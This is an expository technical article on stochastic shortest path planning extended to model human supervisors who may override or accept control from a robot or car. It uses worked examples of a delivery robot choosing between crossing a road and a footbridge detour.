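# Planning when a human may take control: extending stochastic shortest path models

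## The base model and the problem of an uncertain takeover

A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) models an agent that must reach a goal at the least expected total cost when its actions have random outcomes. It is a type of Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken there. *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) recounts that Eaton and Zadeh introduced the problem in 1962 to study pursuit. Planners now use it for robot navigation, among many other uses. The standard model does not represent a person who can take control from the agent.

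Many machines work under a person who can take control. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a campus delivery robot that must ask for approval or supervision before it uses a crosswalk. Suppose that its supervisor can also seize the controls halfway across and drive it back to the kerb. If the robot's plan leaves this out, the estimated cost of crossing will be too low, and the robot may keep trying to cross when a longer route would have a lower cost. It may also get control back in a place for which it has no plan. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved more generally, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, that a policy that solves the ordinary optimality equations is optimal for a world in which nobody overrides the agent, even if somebody does.

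A takeover can cause failures even after it ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, flew a simulated drone through moving traffic in matched pairs of runs, one with a temporary override and one without. With a standard learned policy, the override turned success into failure in about 23% of pairs. In 15% of pairs, the drone collided after regaining control but did not collide in the run without an override. When the policy also received a signal that a supervisor had replaced its last command, the best design cut these rates to about 7% and 4%. The policy was a neural network with a memory, and part of the harm came through that memory, which an SSP policy does not have. The rest came from the changed flight path, a problem any planner faces.

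### The model and its solution

An SSP has six parts: a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, costs $C(s,a)$, a start state $s_0$ and a goal $g$. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The goal is absorbing, which means the agent never leaves it, and actions there have zero cost. Some papers, including *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017), allow a set of goals. This makes no difference, because the goals can be merged into a single state.

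A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total cost of getting from $s$ to the goal under that rule. The optimal value function $V^*$ is the lowest that any policy can achieve, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{a \in A}\Big[\,C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big], \qquad V^*(g)=0.$$

In words, the best expected cost from a state is the cost of the best next action plus the average of the best expected costs from the states it may lead to. Given $V^*$, one can find an optimal policy by choosing an action in each state that minimizes this sum.

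The crossing example is a reduced version of the delivery robot's task, with three states. The robot stands at the kerb and has to reach a door across the road. It can try to cross, but half the time a car comes and it backs off to the kerb. It can also detour to a footbridge. Costs are in minutes.

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb (start) | Cross | 2 | Door with probability 0.5, kerb with probability 0.5 |
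| Kerb (start) | Detour | 1 | Bridge |
| Bridge | Walk on | 4 | Door |
| Door (goal) | Stay | 0 | Door |

Value iteration solves such a problem by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. It puts a guess for the state values into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. If the first guess is zero for every state, the first sweep gives the bridge a value of $4 + 0 = 4$. At the kerb, crossing comes to $2 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$ and the detour to $1 + 0 = 1$, so the kerb gets 1. The detour wrongly looks best because the starting guess set the bridge's value to zero.

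The second sweep corrects it. The bridge's value stays at 4. Crossing now has a value of $2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ and the detour $1 + 4 = 5$, so crossing is best and the kerb's value becomes 2.5. Further sweeps give 3.25, then 3.625, and the values converge to 4, the solution of $V = 2 + 0.5V$. The optimal policy is to keep trying to cross, which has an expected time of 4 minutes, compared with 5 by the bridge.

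If a supervisor turns the robot back on 40% of its attempts, regardless of traffic, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. Crossing then takes $2/0.3$, or about 6.7 minutes on average, even without counting the supervisor's effort. The bridge is now the better choice, but a robot that plans with the table above will still estimate 4 minutes and choose to cross.

Another problem arises when planners compute only a partial policy, as many do to save work when the start state is known. Such a policy covers only the states the robot can reach by following it. In the crossing example, these are the kerb and the door. If a supervisor takes over and parks the robot at the bridge, the policy has no action for that state.

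### The two standard conditions

The Bellman equation is of use only if it has one solution and that solution belongs to a policy that gets to the goal. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), gave the conditions on which most later work rests. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Always crossing (and walking on, if at the bridge) is proper, since the chance of still being at the kerb after $n$ attempts is $0.5^n$, which shrinks to nothing. Their conditions are these:

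- At least one proper policy exists.
- Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

With finitely many states and actions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that the optimal value function is then the only solution to the Bellman equation, and that value iteration converges to it from any starting guess that is zero at the goal. They also proved that some optimal policy is proper and stationary, meaning that it depends only on the present state, not on the time or history. This policy can also be deterministic, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random. More than one policy can be optimal. For example, if the walk from the bridge took 3 minutes, crossing and the detour would tie at 4 minutes and both would be optimal.

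The proof was new partly because it allows negative costs. It does not establish a fixed rate of convergence. In the crossing example, the error halves with each sweep once crossing is the better action, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that the error need not shrink this steadily when some policies are improper.

A builder who adds a human to the model can accidentally break the condition that improper policies have infinite cost. If the robot at the kerb can also wait for the supervisor at no cost, the equation for the kerb becomes $V = \min(2 + 0.5V,\; 5,\; V)$, and every number up to 4 solves it. Value iteration started from zero stays at zero, and the robot waits forever. Started from 5, it converges to 4, and the robot crosses. The guarantee no longer holds because waiting is an improper policy with zero cost.

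The usual solution is to give every step a positive cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems* (2022) notes that when all costs exceed some positive minimum, a policy that fails to reach the goal must accumulate infinite cost, so the infinite-cost condition holds automatically. Where zero costs are unavoidable, one can add a small positive amount to each cost, a method that *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) takes from Bertsekas and Yu. Guillot and Stauffer instead look for the best policy among only the proper ones. They then need only a path to the goal from every state and no cycle with negative total cost, so waiting at zero cost is not a problem.

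Discounting, which gives later costs less weight, is no substitute. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it weakens the incentive to reach the goal at all. Suppose waiting costs 0.1 a step and each step's costs are given 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's. Waiting forever then costs $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ in total, less than a single attempt to cross.

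*Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still assumes both of these conditions for robot motion planning, and *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) assumes them for an agent that learns its environment. Either condition may no longer hold when a human is added to the model, though simple searches of the state graph can test whether a proper policy exists.

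### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. A single dead end rules out a proper policy, because a proper policy must reach the goal from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes what to do instead, which depends on whether the agent can avoid dead ends.

Suppose each attempt to cross carries a 1% chance that a car wrecks the robot and a 49% chance that the robot backs off, and that a wreck costs 1 a minute forever. Value iteration then adds 1 to the value of the wreck in every sweep, so that value never converges. The value of the kerb does converge. After just over fifty sweeps, the growing cost of a wreck makes crossing cost more than the detour, and the kerb's value stays at 5. The robot can avoid this dead end from the start state, so a good plan exists. However, ordinary value iteration never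 terminates, because it updates every state, including the wreck. Methods that search only from the start state can find the plan.

If the bridge is closed, no policy avoids the risk and every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank policies. Kolobov and colleagues propose two solutions. The first sets a finite penalty $D$ for failure, which suits cases like a missed concert, where the loss is the price of the ticket. The second suits cases where lives are at stake, as with climbers. It maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises cost among the policies that achieve that maximum.

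If the agent incurs the finite penalty $D$ only when it reaches a dead end, a state from which success is still possible can be rated worse than failure itself. The remedy is to let the agent give up and incur $D$ as soon as continuing would cost at least as much. With the bridge closed, persistent crossing costs $(2 + 0.01D)/0.51$, which is about 5.9 for a penalty of 100. At a penalty of 4, it costs exactly 4, and at any lower penalty the robot should not set out.

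### Planning with or without the human

Whether a state is a dead end depends on whose abilities count. A robot vacuum cleaner at the foot of the stairs cannot reach the next floor by itself, but its owner can carry it up. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) therefore calls a state a dead end only if the system cannot reach its goal from there even with human intervention, and calls all other states live. Semi-autonomous systems can operate alone under some conditions but may need a human to finish the task, and the paper classifies them by what their planning takes into account.

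A type I system plans as though it were the only actor. Examples are the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Curiosity rover on Mars, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, reports to Earth and waits for engineers to construct a new plan. A type I system cannot guarantee by its own reasoning that it will stay in a live state, although its designer may be able to show from outside that it will. A type II system plans with knowledge of possible human interventions and can count on them to complete the task. A simple example might be a vacuum cleaner that texts its owner to carry it to the second floor.

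Type II planning is not always worth the effort. In the crossing example, crossing remains the better choice as long as the supervisor turns the robot back on fewer than 20% of attempts, so a type I plan would misestimate the cost but still choose the right action. The human is also hard to model because, as Zilberstein notes, people learn, tire, make mistakes and answer late, and there is no complete operational model of human cognition. The case for type II planning is strongest where a takeover is likely enough to change the best action, or where the task cannot be finished without one.

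The agent also cannot observe some of what matters about the human. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each, given the last action and the state it led to. The agent then acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it cannot see, which it updates as evidence arrives. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to its supervisor being attentive, and that an attentive supervisor answers a signal with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.3. If the supervisor answers, the robot's probability that the supervisor is attentive rises to $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 0.75$. Exact beliefs soon become impractical to compute in large problems.

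### What the builder has to decide

A type II model must specify who starts a takeover. The human may take control unasked (an override) or at the agent's request (a handover). For overrides, the model needs a takeover probability $q$, the chance that the human takes control at a given step. This probability may depend on the state, the action and perhaps other factors. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from interventions, uses a gating function to compute it from a recent sequence of states and actions. An SSP can represent this dependence only if its state includes the relevant history. For example, if a supervisor loses patience after the robot has stood in the road for three steps, the state must include a count of those steps. Otherwise, the guarantee of an optimal stationary policy no longer applies to the real task.

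The model must also specify what the human does with the controls. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use a human transition function $\tau$, which gives the probabilities of the states to which the human may take the system. This treats the whole takeover as one step. A model can instead follow the human action by action, using a human policy, as in *Q-OIL*, and a rule for when control returns, which Conrad and colleagues write as a probability that depends on how long the override has lasted. This model is larger, but duration can matter a good deal. In their simulations, one override of twenty steps turned success into failure in about 48% of all matched pairs of runs, and four overrides of five steps each did so in about 30%. These figures come from a policy with memory and may overstate the effect for an SSP planner,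 but that planner would still face traffic that has moved during a long takeover.

The model also needs a human cost, $h$, to represent the person's effort. Basich and colleagues combine it with the ordinary action cost and a cost for the mode of operation, most simply as a weighted sum. The designer must set the weights by judging how many minutes of a robot's time equal one minute of a person's. If $h$ is too low, the plan will rely too heavily on the supervisor.

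Last, the builder has to specify what the agent can observe. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) models a person and a web-browsing agent working together as a POMDP in which the person may step in at any time. Conrad and colleagues assume that their drone learns only that somebody replaced its last command, not who did so or why. The extended model can remain an SSP if the observed state includes everything that affects $q$ and $\tau$, but if the supervisor's attention or skill is hidden and affects either of them, the agent has to plan using a belief about the hidden state.

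## Writing a possible override into the costs and transitions

In a competence-aware system, the agent chooses both an action and how closely a human takes part in it at each step. Basich and colleagues introduced this extension of the SSP in 2020. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, changed some of the rules on overrides. Both versions can represent the takeover probability $q$, the human transition function $\tau$ and the human cost $h$. The extended model has more states and actions than the original SSP, but a standard solver can still solve it as long as some policy reaches the goal.

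### The three component models

The builder starts with a domain model, which describes the task as an ordinary SSP with transition probabilities $T$ and costs $C$ for an agent that nobody interrupts. The builder then adds an autonomy model, which lists the levels of autonomy and where the agent may use each one, and a feedback model, which describes the human. The main example in both versions has four levels of autonomy.

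| Level | Name | What the human does | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| $l_1$ | Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval, disapproval |
| $l_2$ | Supervised | Watches and can take control | Override, none |
| $l_3$ | Unsupervised | Need not be there | None in 2020; override or none in the journal version |

The feedback model contains $\tau$, $h$, and the feedback profile $\lambda$, which gives the probability of each response to an action at a given level. At the supervised level, $q$ is $\lambda(\text{override})$.

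The three models combine into one whose states and actions are pairs. A state is a pair $(s,l)$, where $s$ is a state of the task and $l$ is the level at which the agent last acted. An action is a pair $(a,l')$, where $l'$ is the level at which the agent will take action $a$. With three task states and four levels, the crossing example grows to twelve states. The robot finishes when it reaches the door, whatever level it used to get there.

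The state includes the last level because the human's response may depend on it. Basich and colleagues suggest that a person who has just been supervising may be less likely to override because they have a better idea of what the system is doing. Including the last level also lets the builder add a small cost for each change of level, which discourages the agent from switching back and forth.

### Which levels the agent may use

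The autonomy profile $\kappa$ lists the levels that the agent may use for each action in each state. In the 2020 version it depends only on the state and the action, while the journal version also lets it depend on the previous level. The solver looks for the lowest-cost policy that uses only the listed levels.

Some of these limits are legal, such as a ban on autonomous driving in a school zone. Others are technical or protect the human. For example, a car might not be allowed to hand control to a drowsy driver. A limit can also be provisional and loosen as the system gains experience. An example from Basich and colleagues shows why the list should vary by state. Their simulated car has to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before entering the lane, it may use only $l_0$ and $l_1$, so it needs either a human driver or explicit permission. Once in the lane, it may use only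 $l_0$ and $l_2$, because stopping there to wait for permission would be dangerous.

A strict profile makes planning easier. If $\kappa$ allows one level for each action, the planning problem is no harder than the original task, but the profile may exclude the best plan. At the other extreme, a designer who knows that the human will always override a forbidden action could allow every level everywhere. Basich and colleagues point out that this shifts responsibility for safety from the designer to the operator. That is risky if the evidence that the human will always override comes from a short trial.

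### The transition function

The original version of the model has this transition function:

$$
\bar T(s' \mid s,a,l') =
\begin{cases}
\tau(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } l'=l_0,\\
\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \lambda(\text{disapproval})\,[s'=s] & \text{if } l'=l_1,\\
\lambda(\text{none})\,T(s' \mid s,a) + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } l'=l_2,\\
T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } l'=l_3.
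\end{cases}
$$

The bracket $[s'=s]$ equals 1 if the task state stays the same and 0 if it changes. Each $\lambda$ depends on the state, the action, the new level and the last level, but the formula omits these arguments for brevity.

At $l_0$ the human performs the action, so the result follows $\tau$. At $l_1$ the agent asks first. If the human approves, the action has its usual random result, and if the human refuses, nothing happens. At $l_2$ either nobody intervenes and the result follows $T$, or the human takes over and the result follows $\tau$. The formula weights each case by its probability. At $l_3$ nobody can intervene, so the original $T$ applies.

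The journal version makes two changes. First, an approved action runs under supervision, so the human can still override it. If the human approves 90% of requests and overrides 20% of the actions that follow, a request leads to an uninterrupted action with probability 0.72, a takeover with probability 0.18 and a refusal with probability 0.1. Second, $l_3$ follows the same formula as $l_2$, with an override probability that should be lower than at $l_2$ and may be zero. A nonzero probability suits a robot with an emergency stop that any passer-by can press. An agent could rule out a takeover by choosing $l_3$ under the 2020 rules, but under the later rules it may only be able to make one less likely.

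Basich and colleagues write that in their driving simulation the agent must choose a different action after a refusal, but the formula doesn't enforce this. A refusal leaves the task state unchanged, so under a stationary policy an agent that asked at $l_1$ will ask again. If the human approves half of all requests, the model predicts that the agent will get approval after two requests on average. But a real supervisor who refused because of poor visibility will probably refuse again a second later. The simplest repair is to record the refusal in the state. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) instead passes control to the human after a refusal, and the human chooses an action by their own policy. This prevents repeated requests but turns every refusal into a takeover, so the builder has to assign it the cost of a takeover.

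The formula also uses the same $\tau$ for a human who performs the action at $l_0$ and for one who overrides it at $l_2$. This is harmless in the journal version's simulations, where the human completes the intended action in both cases. The formula would be wrong for a supervisor who turns the robot back when overriding it but would drive it across the road if asked. With a single $\tau$ fitted to the overrides, the model would predict that the robot stays at the kerb even when it hands over its controls there. For such a supervisor, $\tau$ should depend on the level as well as on the state and action.

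### Keeping the human separate from the task

A solver needs only the combined probabilities $\bar T$. Suppose that an uninterrupted crossing always succeeds and that the supervisor turns the robot back 20% of the time. The builder could enter "door with probability 0.8, kerb with probability 0.2" in the table without mentioning a supervisor. Shekhar and colleagues accept that a standard decision model can express everything this way, but they argue that keeping the human's response separate makes the model easier to inspect and change. If a new supervisor overrides more often, the builder changes $\lambda$ and leaves $T$ alone. In a combined table, the builder might have to change the entries for every state and action that the supervisor watches.

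They demonstrate this on a simulated grid with three bridges, where a robot advises a human whose attention varies. One rule determines how likely the human is to accept advice anywhere on the grid. At the square above one bridge, as attention rises from its lowest level to its highest, the probability that the human accepts the advice to cross rises from 0.47 to 0.86, and the best advice changes from moving left to crossing. The acceptance probabilities come from a formula for how a short-sighted human would weigh the advice, not from observations of people. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method is convenient, but provides little evidence about how real supervisors respond.

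### Three kinds of cost

The extended model keeps three costs apart until the last step. The first is the ordinary cost of the action, $C$. The second, $\mu$, is the cost of operating at a given level, such as the time spent waiting for a remote operator or the energy used by more careful sensing. The third is the human cost, $h$, which may cover stress or exertion as well as time. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the combined cost is

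$$\bar C = w_1\,C + w_2\,\mu + w_3\,h.$$

The 2020 version allows any function that combines the three. According to the journal version, its results may not hold for other ways of handling several objectives, so a builder who wants to give one cost absolute priority over another would have to recheck those results.

In the journal version's driving simulation, for example, a turn at a junction costs 10 and waiting costs 1. The human cost is 10 at $l_0$, 2 at $l_1$, 1 at $l_2$ and 0 at $l_3$. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10, on the assumption that the human then completes the action.

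These last two costs depend on the human's response, which is unknown when the agent chooses, so the builder can use their expected value instead. At the supervised level, the human cost becomes $1 + 10\,\lambda(\text{override})$, or 3 if the human overrides a fifth of the time. Using the expected value does not change the best policy, because an SSP minimises expected total cost. With these numbers, supervision has a lower human cost than full manual control when the override probability is below 0.9.

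A fixed $h$ leaves out fatigue. The tenth takeover in an hour is probably harder on a person than the first. Basich and colleagues note that letting $h$ depend on the previous level captures a little of this effect. Adding the operator's condition to the state captures more.

### The crossing example with an override

To simplify the calculation, suppose there is no traffic and the robot always reaches the door if nobody overrides it. Each attempt costs 2, and the detour by the footbridge now costs 10 in total. With probability $q$, the supervisor overrides the attempt, at a human cost of 5, and returns the robot to the kerb. All weights are 1, and watching adds no separate cost.

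Let $V$ be the expected cost of crossing, for a robot that tries again after every override. Each attempt costs 2, plus an expected human cost of $5q$. With probability $q$ the robot is then back where it started and faces $V$ again:

$$V = 2 + 5q + qV, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{2+5q}{1-q}.$$

The crossing costs 3.75 at $q = 0.2$ and 9 at $q = 0.5$. It costs the same as the footbridge when $2 + 5q = 10(1-q)$, so $q = 8/15$, or about 0.53. For larger $q$, the robot should take the footbridge.

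The cost rises steeply because each override adds a supervisor cost of 5 and wastes the robot's attempt. The robot makes $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average, and all but the last end in an override. At $q = 0.5$, it averages two attempts and one override, so the 9 consists of 4 for the robot and 5 for the supervisor. If traffic also forces the robot back on some attempts, and an attempt that nobody overrides succeeds with probability $p$, the formula becomes $(2+5q)/(p(1-q))$.

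The weight on the human cost can change which route the robot chooses. With a weight of zero, the formula is $2/(1-q)$, and crossing has a lower expected cost than the detour until $q$ reaches 0.8. Just below that point, the supervisor turns the robot back almost four times on average for each successful crossing. At $q = 0.7$, a robot that ignores the supervisor's effort estimates a cost of about 6.7 and crosses. Counting that effort raises the cost to about 18.3, nearly twice that of the detour.

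The same numbers show why it can help to keep the last level in the state. Suppose that a supervisor who has just been watching overrides 20% of attempts, but one who has not been watching is surprised and overrides 50%. A robot that arrives at the kerb unsupervised and crosses at once, under supervision, has an expected cost of $2 + 2.5 + 0.5 \times 3.75$, or about 6.4. After an override the supervisor is watching, so the second attempt uses the lower figure of 3.75. If the robot first waits for a minute under supervision, at a cost of 1, the expected total is 4.75. A model without the last level can't find this plan, because it treats the robot at the kerb as being in the same state whether or not the supervisor has been watching.

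### When the takeover comes

The transition function gives the chance of a takeover at each step, and these chances determine when the first takeover is likely to occur. Let $q_t$ be the probability of a takeover at step $t$, given that none has happened before. For the first takeover to come at step $t$, the human must hold back at every earlier step and then act. Along a given path, the probability of this is

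$$P(\text{first takeover at step } t) = q_t \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} (1-q_i).$$

Suppose a crossing takes three steps and the supervisor, who is most nervous in the middle of the road, takes over with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 at each step in turn. The first takeover then comes at step one with probability 0.1, at step two with probability $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and at step three with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.063$. The robot gets across undisturbed with probability 0.567. Treating the whole crossing as one action therefore means setting $q$ to 0.433, which gives an expected cost of about 7.3. This shortcut is exact only if an override has the same cost and result wherever it happens.

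The same formula appears in survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Statisticians call $q_t$ the discrete hazard. *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives the probability of surviving past a step as the product of the $(1-q_i)$ through that step, and *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) derives the probability of an event at a particular step from the hazard.

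If $q$ is the same at every step, the formula reduces to $q(1-q)^{t-1}$, the geometric distribution. *Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (2017) uses this distribution for players who are equally likely to give up a game at any session. An agent that keeps acting then waits $1/q$ steps on average for its first takeover, or five steps at $q = 0.2$. The distribution is memoryless, so an agent that has gone fifty steps without a takeover has the same expected wait ahead of it as an agent that has just started. A constant $q$ may fit a supervisor whose other duties prompt takeovers at random, but not one who is losing patience and so becomes more likely to take over with each step.

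*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models a human whose patience runs out. Each action adds a penalty to a running total, and the chance that the human stops the agent is a logistic (S-shaped) function of that total minus a constant $b$. With $b = 3$ and a penalty of 1 for each second that a robot blocks the road, the chance is about 12% in the first second, 50% in the third and 88% in the fifth. The chance depends on the whole history, but Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the penalties can act optimally while remembering only the running total. If all penalties are zero, the chance is constant, and the probability of continuing acts like a discount factor.

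When the chance of a takeover depends only on elapsed time, the running total is just a clock. Suppose that the supervisor at the crossing overrides the first attempt with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.5 and every later one with probability 0.8. The kerb becomes three states, one for each stage of the supervisor's patience, and the builder can solve them from the last to the first:

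- At the third attempt or later, crossing until it succeeds would cost $(2+4)/0.2 = 30$, so the robot should take the detour for 10.
- At the second attempt, crossing costs $2 + 2.5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9.5$, slightly less than the detour.
- At the first attempt, crossing costs $2 + 1 + 0.2 \times 9.5 = 4.9$.

The best plan is to try twice and then give up. Without the clock, a deterministic policy must choose the same action at the kerb every time. Always crossing costs 6.9 on average and always detouring costs 10, so the clock lowers the average cost by 2 compared with always crossing. The clock multiplies the number of states by its number of settings, but it can stop counting once the probabilities stop changing. The builder must also decide whether a takeover resets the clock. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, a takeover ends the episode, so this question doesn't arise.

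### What happens after the takeover

The cost of an override depends heavily on when and where the human returns control. In both versions of the competence-aware model, a takeover lasts one step and the agent chooses the next action. Some real arrangements come close to this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), participants corrected a driving agent by turning a steering wheel, and the agent regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. A planner that makes a decision every few seconds can often treat such a correction as one step, but a controller that acts many times a second can't.

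A human may also keep control for longer. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) let the human take over at any step and follow their own policy for a fixed number of steps, at a fixed cost. They suggest treating the takeover as an option, which in reinforcement learning means a policy that runs until a stopping condition is met. Decisions then come at irregular intervals, so the problem becomes a semi-Markov decision process. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses this kind of model for a robot arm that can pass control to automated helpers until they finish, but it treats human takeover as a safety override outside the model.

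An SSP can often absorb a long takeover without becoming a different kind of model. Let $P_H(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that one step under the human's policy leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $c_H(s)$ be the cost of that step. Both are zero-cost and unchanging at the goal, as usual. If the human keeps control for $n$ steps, the expected remaining cost follows from

$$W_0(s) = V(s), \qquad W_k(s) = c_H(s) + \sum_{s'} P_H(s' \mid s)\,W_{k-1}(s').$$

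$W_n(s)$ is then the expected cost once the human takes over in state $s$, excluding any fixed cost of the takeover. Because an SSP does not discount later costs, the length of the takeover matters only through the costs that accumulate and the state in which control returns. The builder can calculate both in advance, add the accumulated cost to the override cost, and use the distribution of return states as $\tau$. The solver can then handle the takeover as an ordinary one-step takeover. If the length is random, the builder averages over it. If the human's behaviour depends on how long they have had control, the advance calculation also needs a counter.

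In the crossing example, suppose the supervisor returns the robot to the kerb and holds it there for four minutes on average, and each minute costs 1. An override now costs 9 in total, and the crossing costs $(2+9q)/(1-q)$. The detour is better when $q$ exceeds $8/19$, or about 0.42. Only the average length of the hold matters here, because the robot returns to the same place however long the supervisor holds it.

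A supervisor might instead finish the task by carrying the robot to the door. The override then costs 5, but the robot doesn't have to try again, so the expected cost is $V = 2 + 5q$. This is at most 7, when the supervisor overrides every attempt, so crossing always has a lower expected cost than the detour.

| Takeover probability $q$ | Robot returns to the kerb at once | Supervisor holds it there for 4 minutes | Supervisor carries it to the door |
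|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 46 | 6 |
| Detour is better when | $q > 0.53$ | $q > 0.42$ | Never |

When $q$ is small, the assumption about what happens after a takeover has little effect on the decision, but at $q = 0.5$ it determines whether the robot should cross. A builder with limited time to observe supervisors may therefore learn more from watching what they do after taking control than from estimating more precisely how often they take it.

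If the supervisor finishes the task, the result also depends on the cost assigned to that help. If carrying the robot to the door costs 20 instead of 5, the expected cost is $2 + 20q$, and the detour is better when $q > 0.4$.

A supervisor may return the robot to the kerb after a fraction $r$ of overrides and carry it to the door after the rest. $\tau$ then gives the kerb probability $r$ and the door probability $1-r$. At the original human cost of 5, the expected cost of crossing is $(2+5q)/(1-rq)$. With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, it is 6, between the 4.5 and the 9 in the table. If $r$ is below 0.3, crossing is the better choice at every value of $q$.

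## Planning a handover that the human may not accept in time

In the competence-aware model, the human always performs the next action when the agent chooses "no autonomy". In practice, a driver who is watching a film may need several seconds to take the wheel, or may not take it at all. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) extend the base model to cover handover requests that can fail. They call the result a semi-autonomous system and apply it to a car that can drive itself only on some roads.

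### Who has control

The model adds the current controller to the state and the desired next controller to the action. In state $(s,i)$ the task is in state $s$ and controller $i$ is in charge. Action $(a,j)$ means that $i$ performs $a$ and that $j$ should have control afterwards. Each controller has its own transition probabilities $T_i$, because a human and a machine may get different results from the same action. A handover function $\rho$ gives the probability that each controller is in charge after an attempted transfer. Together they give

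$$
T\big((s',i') \mid (s,i),(a,j)\big) =
\begin{cases}
T_i(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } i=j=i',\\
T_i(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(i' \mid s,i,j) & \text{if } i\neq j,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose a delivery robot is driving to the kerb and asks its supervisor to take over there. The request succeeds with probability 0.7, in which case the robot arrives under the supervisor's control. If the request fails, or if the robot doesn't ask, it arrives under its own control.

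The zero in the third case means that the human cannot take over unless the agent requests it, and that a human who is driving cannot give up control unless the plan calls for it. To allow overrides as well, a builder can change the agent's probability of keeping control from 1 to $1-q$ and give the human control with probability $q$.

The old controller keeps acting while the request is pending. For example, a car that asks its driver to take over keeps driving, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car may reach a road that it cannot drive.

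### Planning the messages and the route

Getting a driver's attention takes seconds, while driving a route takes minutes or hours. Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, estimates that a single model of both would increase the number of states for Pittsburgh, the smallest map tested, from 198 to about 76,000, a factor of 387. The larger model would also have to be a POMDP, because the car can't observe the driver's attention directly. Wray and colleagues therefore use a small POMDP to choose the messages to the driver and an SSP to choose the roads.

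The state of the POMDP records the time left, the driver's condition, the last message and the time since that message. The car can observe all of these except the driver's condition, for which it has only noisy evidence from a sensor such as an eye tracker. At each step it can send a message, wait or abort. Each message has its own cost because some bother the driver more than others. A continuous alarm, for example, is more effective than a blinking light but also more unpleasant. The attempt ends when the driver takes control, the car aborts or time runs out.

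The designer can solve this POMDP in advance for typical situations, such as a bend or a fast straight road, then simulate many attempts under the resulting policy and use the frequency of each outcome as $\rho$. Each attempt is limited to the time the car needs to drive the current road. If the true success probability is 0.7, an estimate from 100 simulated attempts has a standard error of about 0.05, and one from 10,000 attempts about 0.005. The route planner needs only these probabilities, so a standard SSP solver can find the route.

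With this separation, each attempt starts with equal probability on every possible condition of the driver, so a driver who ignored a request a minute ago is treated the same as one who has just accepted. The message cost also stays in the POMDP. In the driving application, the route planner counts only travel time, so it treats a route with five handovers as no worse than an equally fast route with one. A builder can correct this by adding the expected message cost and the human cost $h$ to every action that requests a handover.

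The message planner also can't change how the car drives, for example by slowing it down to give the driver more time. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a car should plan its messages and its driving together, including how long to wait and what to do if the answer is unclear or never comes. Feng lists a comparison of joint and separate planning as future work, so it is not known how much worse separate planning is in practice.

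### Live states and safe aborts

Wray and colleagues call a state live if the current controller can act there. This test replaces Zilberstein's, which was whether the goal could still be reached, because it is easier to check. A car in autonomous mode on an unmapped road is therefore not in a live state, even with an alert driver in the seat. The model requires every goal state to be live and allows no return from a non-live state to a live one, so a system that leaves the live states fails the task.

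A policy is strong if it never leaves the live states, whichever live state it starts from. Wray calls a policy conditionally strong if this holds from at least one live starting state, and weak if it holds from none. A system is strong if it has a strong optimal policy.

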